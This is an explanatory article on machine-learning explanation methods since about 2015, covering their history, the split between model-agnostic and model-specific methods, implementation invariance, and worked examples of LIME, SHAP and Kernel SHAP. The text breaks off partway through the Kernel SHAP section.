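# Explanation methods for machine learning since 2015: how model-agnostic and model-specific methods work and how they fared under testing

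## Why explanation methods multiplied around 2015

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in features, recorded facts about a case (such as a person's income or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), and returns a prediction. An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a model predicts what it does. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the wish for such explanations back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that had its own explanation component. Around 2015, researchers began to publish explanation methods much faster. LIME and SHAP, which work on any model, and Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps for image-recognition networks, all appeared in the next few years.

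### Models that people can and cannot read

Some models hardly need a separate explanation. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a reader can look up what each feature does. A decision tree takes a case through a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalls growing a tree on Colorado court records to find out what was delaying criminal trials. One of its questions separated a slow "District N" from the rest. After showing the tree to the state's judges, Breiman overheard one tell another that he already knew District N was slow.

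A random forest is more accurate than a single decision tree but harder to interpret. It combines the votes of 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness in its training data and in the questions used to split that data. On a letter-recognition task, Breiman's single tree got 12.4% of the test cases wrong and his forest 3.4%. He gave trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how a hundred trees reach a majority vote.

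Deep neural networks are harder still to understand. They pass the input through many layers of small computing units and store what they learn in the strengths of the connections between those units. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, attribute the difficulty to the way a trained network represents a concept, as a large collection of real numbers. A person can read all of those numbers without learning how the model works.

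Often a model's outputs need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal-code sorting as an example. They argue that explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a model, because a good test score then leaves something out. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes such a case, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risks than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those patients had received the same care.

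People want explanations to help them find such faults, decide how far to trust a system, contest decisions that went against them, and, in science, form hypotheses about the world from a model that predicts it well.

A loan application illustrates most of the basic terms. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying but gives one applicant, Ana, 38%, and the bank turns her down. An account of that prediction worked out after training, without changing the model, is a post hoc explanation. It is local if it concerns only Ana's case, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves over the whole data set, for instance that debt generally weighs more than age. A common form of local explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. Ana's debts might contribute minus 25 percentage points, her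 short time in her job minus 12 and her income plus 5, which together put her 32 points below the average. Many methods compute such numbers by perturbation, which means changing part of the input, such as the debt figure, running the model again and recording how far the output moves.

All these terms concern the model, not whether it is right about Ana. Martens and colleagues point out that why a system refused someone credit differs from why that person is not creditworthy, and that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing the two.

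### Explainers before the surge

Each of these ideas was in print by 2010. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that runs made-up cases through a neural network and grows a decision tree that reproduces the outputs. An imitation like this is now called a surrogate model. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can generate more, and in the paper's experiments it used at least 1,000 to choose each split.

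Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and measured fidelity, the share of new cases on which tree and network agree. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. The extracted trees also predicted better than trees grown directly on the data. On heart disease, their accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for the standard tree algorithm and 84.5% for the network. TREPAN does not use the network's internal structure, and its inventors noted that it could also be applied to other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

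Breiman had a partial remedy for the F he gave his forests. *Random Forests* (2001), which introduced them, also included a measure of variable importance. For each tree, the measure shuffles one feature's values among the cases the tree did not train on, runs those cases through the tree again and records how much the error rate rises. In *The Two Cultures*, he tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features each. The forest's error was 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, and the shuffling picked out features 12 and 17. Yet a forest that used only one of them had the same 14.3% error as a forest that used both. The two features were highly correlated and carried nearly the same information, so anyone who read their scores as separate contributions would have counted that information twice.

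Importance scores of this sort are global. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that a view over the whole data set can hide local effects that cancel each other out. They explained a single prediction by the gradient of the predicted probability p at that case, ∇p(x₀), which gives how fast the probability rises or falls as each feature increases slightly. For classifiers that output only a label and have no gradient, they fitted a smooth stand-in to the classifier's predicted labels and used the stand-in's gradient. On a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, the method showed that smaller petals distinguish *Iris setosa* from *Iris versicolor* and larger petals distinguish *Iris virginica* from *Iris versicolor*, two reasons that a single importance score for petal size would have merged.

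Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, found a flaw in methods that perturb one feature at a time. If a model computes "a OR b" and both features are 1, the output is 1, and hiding either one alone doesn't change it. These methods therefore wrongly give neither feature any credit.

Their own method considers every subset of the features. With neither value known, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four possible combinations give 1. Knowing either value, or both, raises it to 1. They split this gain of 1/4 between the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average amount that player adds over all orders of joining the game. The first feature to join adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 1/8. The number of subsets doubles with every additional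 feature, and the paper's practical contribution was a way to estimate the answer from a random sample. Lundberg and Lee (2016) present *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, the forerunner of SHAP, as an extension of this method.

### Dating the take-off

In 2012 a deep network with 60 million parameters won the ImageNet challenge, a competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the result an earthquake for the field because it showed engineers how much performance they could gain from models that weren't designed for people to understand.

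The 2015 date comes from *Interpretable Machine Learning* by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020). In August 2020, they looked up "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI" in Google's search trends and in Web of Science, a database of research articles, and judged from the curves that the field began to grow quickly around 2015.

A search for either of the two phrases could easily miss all the earlier work, because Craven and Shavlik wrote of "comprehensible" representations and rule extraction, Breiman of variable importance, and Baehrens and colleagues of explaining decisions. Terminology has remained inconsistent. Rudin and colleagues (2021) complain in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* that newer papers fold an older field into "XAI", and that some papers with "explainability" in the title are about interpretability and vice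 versa. A broader search finds far more papers. In early 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim searched Google Scholar and found over 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years. Raw counts also rise as machine learning grows, even if the share of researchers working on explanation does not.

The dates of the methods themselves are better evidence, and they point to the same period. The table gives the year each method first became public.

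| Year | Method | Models it works on | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gradient saliency maps | image networks | heatmap over pixels |
| 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | neural networks | heatmap or feature scores |
| 2016 | LIME | any | weights of a small local model |
| 2016 | Grad-CAM | convolutional image networks | coarse heatmap over regions |
| 2017 | Integrated Gradients | any with gradients | feature scores |
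| 2017 | SHAP | any | feature scores from Shapley values |
| 2017 | Counterfactual explanations | any | a change that would alter the decision |
| 2018 | Anchors | any classifier | an if-then rule |
| 2018 | TreeSHAP | trees and forests | feature scores from Shapley values |

There are many other methods. In 2018, for example, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* added another that fits a readable model to the neighbourhood of one case and takes the explanation from that model.

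### What drove the surge

Deep learning is the best-supported cause, though the evidence is mostly a matter of dates. The ImageNet result came first, and several of the early methods in the table work only on neural networks. Opacity cannot be the only cause, because Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability in 2001 and no comparable burst of methods followed. Automated decisions had become more widespread in the meantime. By 2016 Lipton could list programs that approved credit, filtered job applicants and predicted for courts who would reoffend.

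A second candidate is DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ran a programme called Explainable AI. The agency formulated it in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In August 2016, Gunning told prospective bidders to expect 8 to 12 teams building systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Work began in May 2017 with 11 such teams and one more on the psychology of explanation. LIME was in print by then, and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) cites it as an example of the research on which the agency based its plans. So the programme joined a movement that was already under way. It brought money and probably the name, since Martens and colleagues report that the term XAI is generally credited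 to DARPA. If so, the programme's title accounts for part of the rise of one of the two phrases that Molnar and colleagues counted.

European data-protection law also looks late as an explanation for a rise that began around 2015, though it clearly gave authors a reason to cite from 2016 onwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim called the need for rigour urgent because a 2016 regulation would, as they read it, require algorithms that significantly affect people to provide explanations by 2018. Lipton cited the same "right to explanation" and added that nobody knew what form such an explanation should take or how to prove one correct and not merely soothing.

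Workshops and free software helped the methods spread. Lipton presented his paper at a 2016 workshop on human interpretability in machine learning, where Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) also argued for LIME in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. Gunning and Aha mention a series of similar meetings at the large conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. Molnar and colleagues list free packages such as iml and DALEX for R and Alibi and InterpretML for Python. With these, an analyst can run in a few lines of code methods that would otherwise take weeks to program, but the packages mostly implement existing methods. Most likely, deep learning created the demand, and the funding, the law and the software then enlarged a field that had already begun to grow.

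### Two early warnings

In his paper for that workshop, Lipton complained that authors kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had managed to write it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined. Some authors wanted grounds for trust, while others wanted clues about causes, assurance that a model would still work in new conditions, or a check on fairness. A technique that serves one of these aims may not serve another.

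Lipton also separated transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. He warned that someone who adjusts post hoc explanations until users like them may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" while concealing discrimination. He asked anyone offering a post hoc method to state a clear objective and show evidence that the method achieves it.

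Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what such evidence would look like. They wrote that existing evaluations relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it," and they proposed three levels of testing. The most demanding tests explanations with their intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding level gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such scores most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, and they left open the problem of which scores to trust.

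Researchers kept developing methods without waiting for an answer, and five of the nine in the table came out after both papers. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, technical shortcomings had emerged in several prominent approaches by 2020, and researchers had amended many of these approaches or developed alternatives. The definition has been harder to settle. Molnar and colleagues still listed it among the field's open challenges in 2020, and Martens and colleagues found no agreement in 2025 on what makes an explanation good.

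### Four senses in which a method can survive scrutiny

Without an agreed definition, the question of whether a method "works" has several answers, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

A method can hold up mathematically. Its inventors usually claim that its results have certain properties, such as completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline output. Ana's attributions, for example, added up to the 32 points between her and the average applicant. A proof can confirm that a method has such a property, and can also show that the property does not guarantee what users think it does.

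An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes. If the bank tells Ana that her short time in her job counted against her, but the model doesn't use that feature, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. A method can be mathematically sound and still give unfaithful explanations. TREPAN did exactly what its designers specified, but on the DNA task its tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven.

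Whether an explanation helps also depends on who receives it. For its evaluations, DARPA planned to compare users who received explanations with users who received partial explanations, none, or an ordinary system that could not explain itself. It planned to measure how well users did the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately, and to ask whether they were satisfied. Results on these measures can differ. For example, a loan officer may have no use for a faithful list of a hundred features, while readers may be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

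Finally, a method can survive simply because practitioners keep using it out of habit, for convenience or because of regulation. The paper that introduced Breiman's random forests and their importance measure, for example, had more than 60,000 citations on Google Scholar by September 2020, although Molnar and colleagues note that the measure tends to score correlated features too high.

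## What separates model-agnostic from model-specific methods

A model-agnostic method needs only a model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works on any model. Suppose a bank's model gives Ana only a 38% chance of repaying, and she asks an adviser to find out why. If the bank lets the adviser submit made-up applications and see the resulting probabilities, the adviser can explain the prediction by perturbation, which means changing parts of the application and seeing how the probability changes. A model-specific method needs something from inside the model, such as its weights, gradients, activations (the values that a network's units take for one input) or tree structure, so it works only on models that have those parts.

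Knowing the model's type also counts as access. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) defines the model-agnostic setting as one where the model has no "known or accessible architecture". If the adviser knew that the bank's model added up three weighted features, they could work out every weight from four queries, one with all features at zero and three with a single feature set to 1 and the others at zero. Without that knowledge, the same queries would only show the model's output for those four applications.

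### Two distinctions that cut across this one

People often confuse this distinction with two others. One is whether an explanation is post hoc or comes from a model that is interpretable by design, whose own parts serve as the explanation. The other is whether the explanation is local or global. The table gives examples of the combinations.

| Access and origin | Local example | Global example |
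|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic, post hoc | LIME's weights for one prediction | TREPAN's tree, grown from a network's outputs |
| Model-specific, post hoc | a Grad-CAM heatmap for one photograph | how near the top of a forest's trees each feature first appears |
| Model-specific, by design | the path of one case through a decision tree | the weights of a linear regression |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a taxonomy for models that analyze tissue images, calls the three distinctions independent, which is true except that no method is both model-agnostic and interpretable by design. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) points out that models that are interpretable by design are model-specific by definition, because a linear regression's weights, for example, can be interpreted only in a linear regression.

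Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that "interpretable by design" is also a claim researchers must verify before trusting. Their example is attention, a component that weights the words of a text as a network processes them. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The pathology taxonomy still lists attention weights among the explanations that are part of the model.

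### The 2016 case for closed boxes

Ribeiro and colleagues argued at a 2016 workshop that explanations should be separate from the model. An analyst can then use whichever model predicts best, including a deep network. The analyst can also choose the form of the explanation, giving one user a short list of reasons and another a long set of rules for the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case where users found 41 rules overwhelming and another where a user patiently analysed 29,050 rules.

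An explanation can also use different features from the model. Many text models turn words into embeddings, long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but a query-based method can delete whole words and report its results in words. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same sort of bar chart to explain how two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on sentence embeddings, handled the sentence "This is not bad." For the network, both "not" and "bad" received positive weights, because the prediction was positive only when both words were present.

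A common format for explanations makes it easier to compare competing models, and to replace one without retraining the people who read them. Molnar and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an explanation tied to one type of model fits badly with how analysts usually work, since they try many types and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that model-agnostic methods have drawbacks. A complex model may be hard to understand as a whole, and explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different cases. Where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, a black-box model may be unacceptable. Incorporating a user's corrections is also harder without access to the model's parts. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning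 Models*, add that query-based methods can run slowly on complex models or inputs with many features, and that their explanations vary with the sample of inputs drawn.

The 2016 paper argued mainly against restricting oneself to interpretable models such as small trees and sparse linear models. It did not argue against saliency maps, which also let the analyst use a very complex network. Its arguments about comparing and replacing models of different types are the strongest ones to apply against saliency maps.

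### What access to the internals buys

The clearest advantage of model-specific methods is speed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Estimating Shapley values by adding the pixels one at a time takes 10,000 calls to the network for a single ordering, and a good estimate averages many orderings. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, which takes 20 to 300 calls.

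*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses a different shortcut for trees, based on the fact that a feature absent from a tree gets no credit from it. In models built with the CatBoost library, a tree uses no more features than it has levels, and it rarely has more than 15. The calculation for one tree therefore rarely involves more than 2¹⁵, or 32,768, subsets of features, even if the data set has hundreds of features. A query-only method cannot use this shortcut because it has no information about which features share a tree.

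Access to a model's internals can also make the answer exact, though it doesn't always. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe model-agnostic estimates as generally correct on average but varying randomly between runs, and model-specific methods as much faster but sometimes less exact. They measured the sampling methods' errors on data sets with 10, 79 and 280 features against true values computed with a version of TreeSHAP, which reads the structure of the trees.

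Some facts about a model cannot be learned by querying it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's computation step by step. A network that has memorised its answers and one that has learned a general procedure may give the same outputs on every input tried so far. Inspecting their internals might distinguish them before an unusual input makes their outputs differ.

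### Cases that strain the definition

Gradient-based methods are awkward to classify. Any model with a smooth numerical output has a gradient, which is a property of the function from inputs to outputs, but software normally computes it by working backwards through a network, which requires internal access. Carrillo and colleagues' table lists the gradient-based explanations of Baehrens and colleagues as model-agnostic and Integrated Gradients as specific to neural networks.

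A method can also estimate a model's gradient from queries alone. In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2023) add random noise to an image many times and record the model's confidence each time. They average the noise patterns, giving more weight to those that produced higher confidence, and the result approximates the gradient. Like Integrated Gradients, their method works along a path from a baseline image to the real one, combining these estimates.

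They gave the method 5,000 queries per image and scored it by how far the model's confidence fell as they replaced the highest-rated pixels with baseline values. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, it scored 0.947, against 0.943 for Integrated Gradients and 0.865 for LIME. On photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, it scored 0.795, against 0.881 for Integrated Gradients, although the gap narrowed with more queries. Internal access to gradients therefore mostly saves effort. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that as the number of samples grows, a variant of LIME converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

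It also makes little sense to call the Shapley value itself model-agnostic or model-specific, because those terms describe the algorithms used to compute it. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms for computing Shapley-value explanations. Some, such as Kernel SHAP, are model-agnostic, while others are built for linear models, trees or deep networks.

Methods that measure the influence of training examples fit neither class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats them as a separate branch of the field, alongside explaining predictions and studying a model's internal mechanics. A straight line fitted through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the same as one fitted through (0, 0) and (2, 2), so neither querying the line nor inspecting its slope and intercept can reveal which points produced it. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, which works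 for any type of model but requires the training data and procedure. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining.

How much a method can learn from queries alone depends on what the model returns. Some hosted models return only text, which rules out methods that read internals and hampers many model-agnostic ones. Cai and Wunder's method, for example, needs a numerical confidence score. If the service varies its answers, Ana's adviser could submit her application 100 times and count the approvals. But 38 approvals out of 100 would have a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 5 points her income contributed. A counterfactual explanation is easier to obtain, because the adviser only has to find a change that turns a refusal into an approval.

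### One function, two models

If two models give the same output for every input, a purely query-based method must explain them identically, provided it uses the same queries and random choices. A method that reads the models' internals may explain them differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

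One example uses 2,500 records with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either low or high. The model outputs 10 if the features match and −5 if they differ. Both are low in 500 records, both are high in 1,500, and each mixed combination occurs 250 times, so the average output is 7. Tree A splits on x₁ first and tree B on x₂ first, but they compute the same function. The record being explained has both features low, so its attributions must sum to 10 − 7 = 3.

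One version of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, uses the number of training records in each branch to estimate the output when only some features are known. Suppose only x₁ is known. In tree A, the case follows the low branch at the first split, and the 750 records there have an average output of 5. In tree B, the first split is on the unknown x₂, so the algorithm follows both branches, weights them by their 750 and 1,750 records, and gets −0.5. When only x₂ is known, the two results are the other way round. Averaging what x₁ adds when it joins first and when it joins second gives

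Tree A: ½ [(5 − 7) + (10 − (−0.5))] = 4.25

Tree B: ½ [(−0.5 − 7) + (10 − 5)] = −1.25

The attribution for x₂ is −1.25 in the first tree and 4.25 in the second. In each tree, the attributions for x₁ and x₂ add up to 3, as completeness requires, but x₁ counts in favour of the output in the first tree and against it in the second. A query-based calculation sets x₁ to low in all 2,500 records, runs the model and gets an average output of −0.5 from either tree. Setting x₂ to low gives the same average, so each feature receives 1.5 in both trees.

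Filom and colleagues built another such pair and chose the numbers so that the two trees' first splits would score almost equally well in training, which means training could plausibly produce either tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different feature first in each tree for at least 27% of the data points. Filom and colleagues, who worked at a US financial company, note that American lenders must tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision.

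Neural networks have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks with identical outputs that receive different attributions from DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the prediction score backwards layer by layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports a more extreme case in a large image network, set up so that parts of the input had no connection to the output. Adding units whose effects cancelled out left every output unchanged, but under one common rule for relevance propagation, nearly all the attribution moved to the disconnected parts, where the correct amount is zero. These networks were built to expose the fault, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary ones.

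### Whether explanations should depend on the implementation

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a requirement they named implementation invariance, under which any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs must receive identical attributions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already stated the idea. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. A network often has more weights than it needs, so training from different starting points may produce different weights that compute the same function. They consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for this reason. Liu and colleagues likewise call TreeSHAP's dependence on a model's internals "concerning" when the aim is to explain a black-box model.

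The opposite answer is that two models with the same outputs may need different explanations, because one explanation cannot describe two different computations. This view rejects an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They set out the assumption without defending it. The difference matters to an engineer who plans to edit or retrain a network, since two networks that behave identically today may respond differently to the same change.

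The right answer depends on whether the user wants to know about the function or the computation. Ana wants to know how her application affected the result, and her refusal letter should not change because the bank's software split on debt before income. Implementation invariance is therefore the better default for feature attributions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't help the engineer who wants to understand the computation either, because nobody can work out how tree A is organised from a score of 4.25 for x₁.

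Invariance is a weak requirement, however, because a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. Methods that read a model's internals can satisfy it too. Integrated Gradients does, and so does the interventional version of TreeSHAP, which Chen and colleagues used for their reference values. Both use the internals to compute a quantity that depends only on the model's outputs and the chosen baseline data.

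People who want to know how a model computes its output face a different difficulty, because its internals don't dictate a single description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a circuit, a part of a network that performs some task, has different valid interpretations at different levels of abstraction. At one extreme, the circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is accurate but useless.

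Scientists who hope to learn about nature from a model also need evidence that the phenomenon is organised like the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and the explanation describes the model correctly. Both could be true even if the phenomenon is organised differently, because testing the predictions and comparing the explanation with the model don't show how the phenomenon itself is organised.

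## How model-agnostic methods work

Model-agnostic methods differ in how they alter a model's inputs and how they use the resulting outputs. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual explanations explain one prediction at a time, while permutation importance and effect plots describe the model over a whole data set.

### LIME: a linear model of one neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around any one input. Its method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near that input and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation.

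The analyst first chooses which parts of the input the explanation will use. In a text these are usually words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME represents the input as a row of 1s, with one entry for each part. It then changes some of the 1s to 0s and converts each altered row back into a text or image, with the corresponding words deleted or patches greyed out, before running the model on it.

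The choice of which parts of the input to use limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. A list of image patches cannot explain its predictions, because the tint covers the whole picture.

LIME then creates altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep, then which ones. A four-word sentence has only 16 possible copies, but a text of 50 different words has about 10¹⁵, so LIME works from a sample. It runs the model on every sampled copy z and records the output f(z), for example the probability that a review is positive.

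Copies close to the original count for more than distant ones. The weight of a copy is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original, D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance, which here depends only on the share of words that remain. If σ is 0.5, a copy of "This is not bad" with one word missing is at a distance of 0.13 and has a weight of 0.93. A copy with only one word left is at a distance of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.37.

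Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros for copy z. The sum measures how badly g imitates the model, and errors on close copies add most to it. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it zero for a linear model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for a longer one, so K simply caps the length of the explanation.

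Finding the best K parts exactly would mean trying every combination, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty gradually, so that parts enter the linear model one after another, and stops when it has K of them. It then refits the weights of those K parts by ordinary least squares, because the Lasso penalty makes them too small.

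LIME shows the user a short list of words or image patches with positive and negative weights. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and labeled 94% of held-out messages correctly. For one message, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

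The linear model need not agree with the original model, even on the input it is meant to explain. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) applied LIME to three predictions of a tree-based classifier. For the median prediction, the classifier's probability and the linear model's differed by 0.17. The intercept, the linear model's value before it adds any feature's contribution, was 0.70. The contributions were therefore mostly deductions from a high starting point, which a list of the weights alone does not show.

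LIME explains one prediction at a time. To show how the whole model behaves, Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, which selects a few cases whose explanations are representative of the model and overlap little.

### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) requires completeness: the attributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. A small example shows why this takes some care. Suppose a model computes

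f(a, b) = 2a + 4ab

and the task is to explain its output at a = 1, b = 1 against a baseline where both are 0. The output is 6 and the baseline output is 0. With only a switched on the model returns 2, and with only b switched on it returns 0.

The obvious approach is to remove one feature at a time, which measures how much the output depends on that feature while the other is present. Removing a lowers the output by 6, and removing b lowers it by 4. These drops can't be used as shares of the prediction because they add up to 10, while the two features together contribute only 6. The sum counts twice the 4 that the features produce only together.

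The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the features could arrive. If a comes first it adds 2, and if it comes second it adds 6, so its average is 4. Feature b adds 0 or 4, so its average is 2. These do add up to 6. For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds to that set. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the first bracket as the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, for instance, a feature comes first with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/3, and each of the other two has a 1/6 chance of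 being the only one ahead of it.

The Shapley formula takes the value function v(S) as given. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output given the values of the features in S. Its algorithms usually approximate this average by filling in the other features as if all features were independent.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where the example model returns 2, the prediction of 6 is a rise of only 4. Feature a has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets 0 and b gets all 4. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that both sets of attributions are valid because they are based on different comparisons.

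### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods, among them LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, described a prediction in the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the output with no features present. The methods differed only in how they computed the φ values.

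Lundberg and Lee listed three properties that feature attributions should have. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Changing the example to 3a + 4ab raises what a adds from 2 or 6 to 3 or 7, so its attribution must not fall below its earlier value of 4, and the Shapley value meets this requirement by rising to 5.

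Their theorem is that the Shapley values are the only attributions of this form with all three properties. Lloyd Shapley proved the original version in 1953 from slightly different conditions. Sarpong and Commey summarise his argument, which can be applied to the example function, the sum of 2a and 4ab. Feature b doesn't affect 2a, and a feature with no effect must get nothing, so a gets the whole 2. In 4ab, a and b play identical roles, so by symmetry each gets half of the 4. Attributions for a sum of functions must equal the sum of the attributions for each function, so a gets 4 in total and b gets 2. Any value function can be split into pieces of this kind, so the conditions allow only one set of attributions.

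Lundberg and Lee built on Peyton Young's 1985 proof, which relies on symmetry and a condition similar to consistency. They regarded symmetry as redundant. But a rule that always adds a before b also satisfies the three properties as they word them, and it gives a 2 and b 4. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a fourth condition to exclude that rule. Few people would object, since symmetry only requires that features with identical roles get identical credit.

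Shapley values were used to explain models well before SHAP. In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin explained linear regressions by retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 sampling method avoided the retraining. With SHAP, Lundberg and Lee contributed the common framework and a new way to compute the values.

### Kernel SHAP and the worked example

That new way, Kernel SHAP, is a regression like LIME's with a different set of weights and no complexity penalty. The weight of a row z′ with |z′| features present is

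π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many features out of M. With four features, rows with one or three features present have a weight of 1/4 and rows with two have 1/8. LIME's weights fall steadily as parts disappear, but these are high at both ends, where a row shows what one feature does almost alone or what its removal does to an almost complete input.

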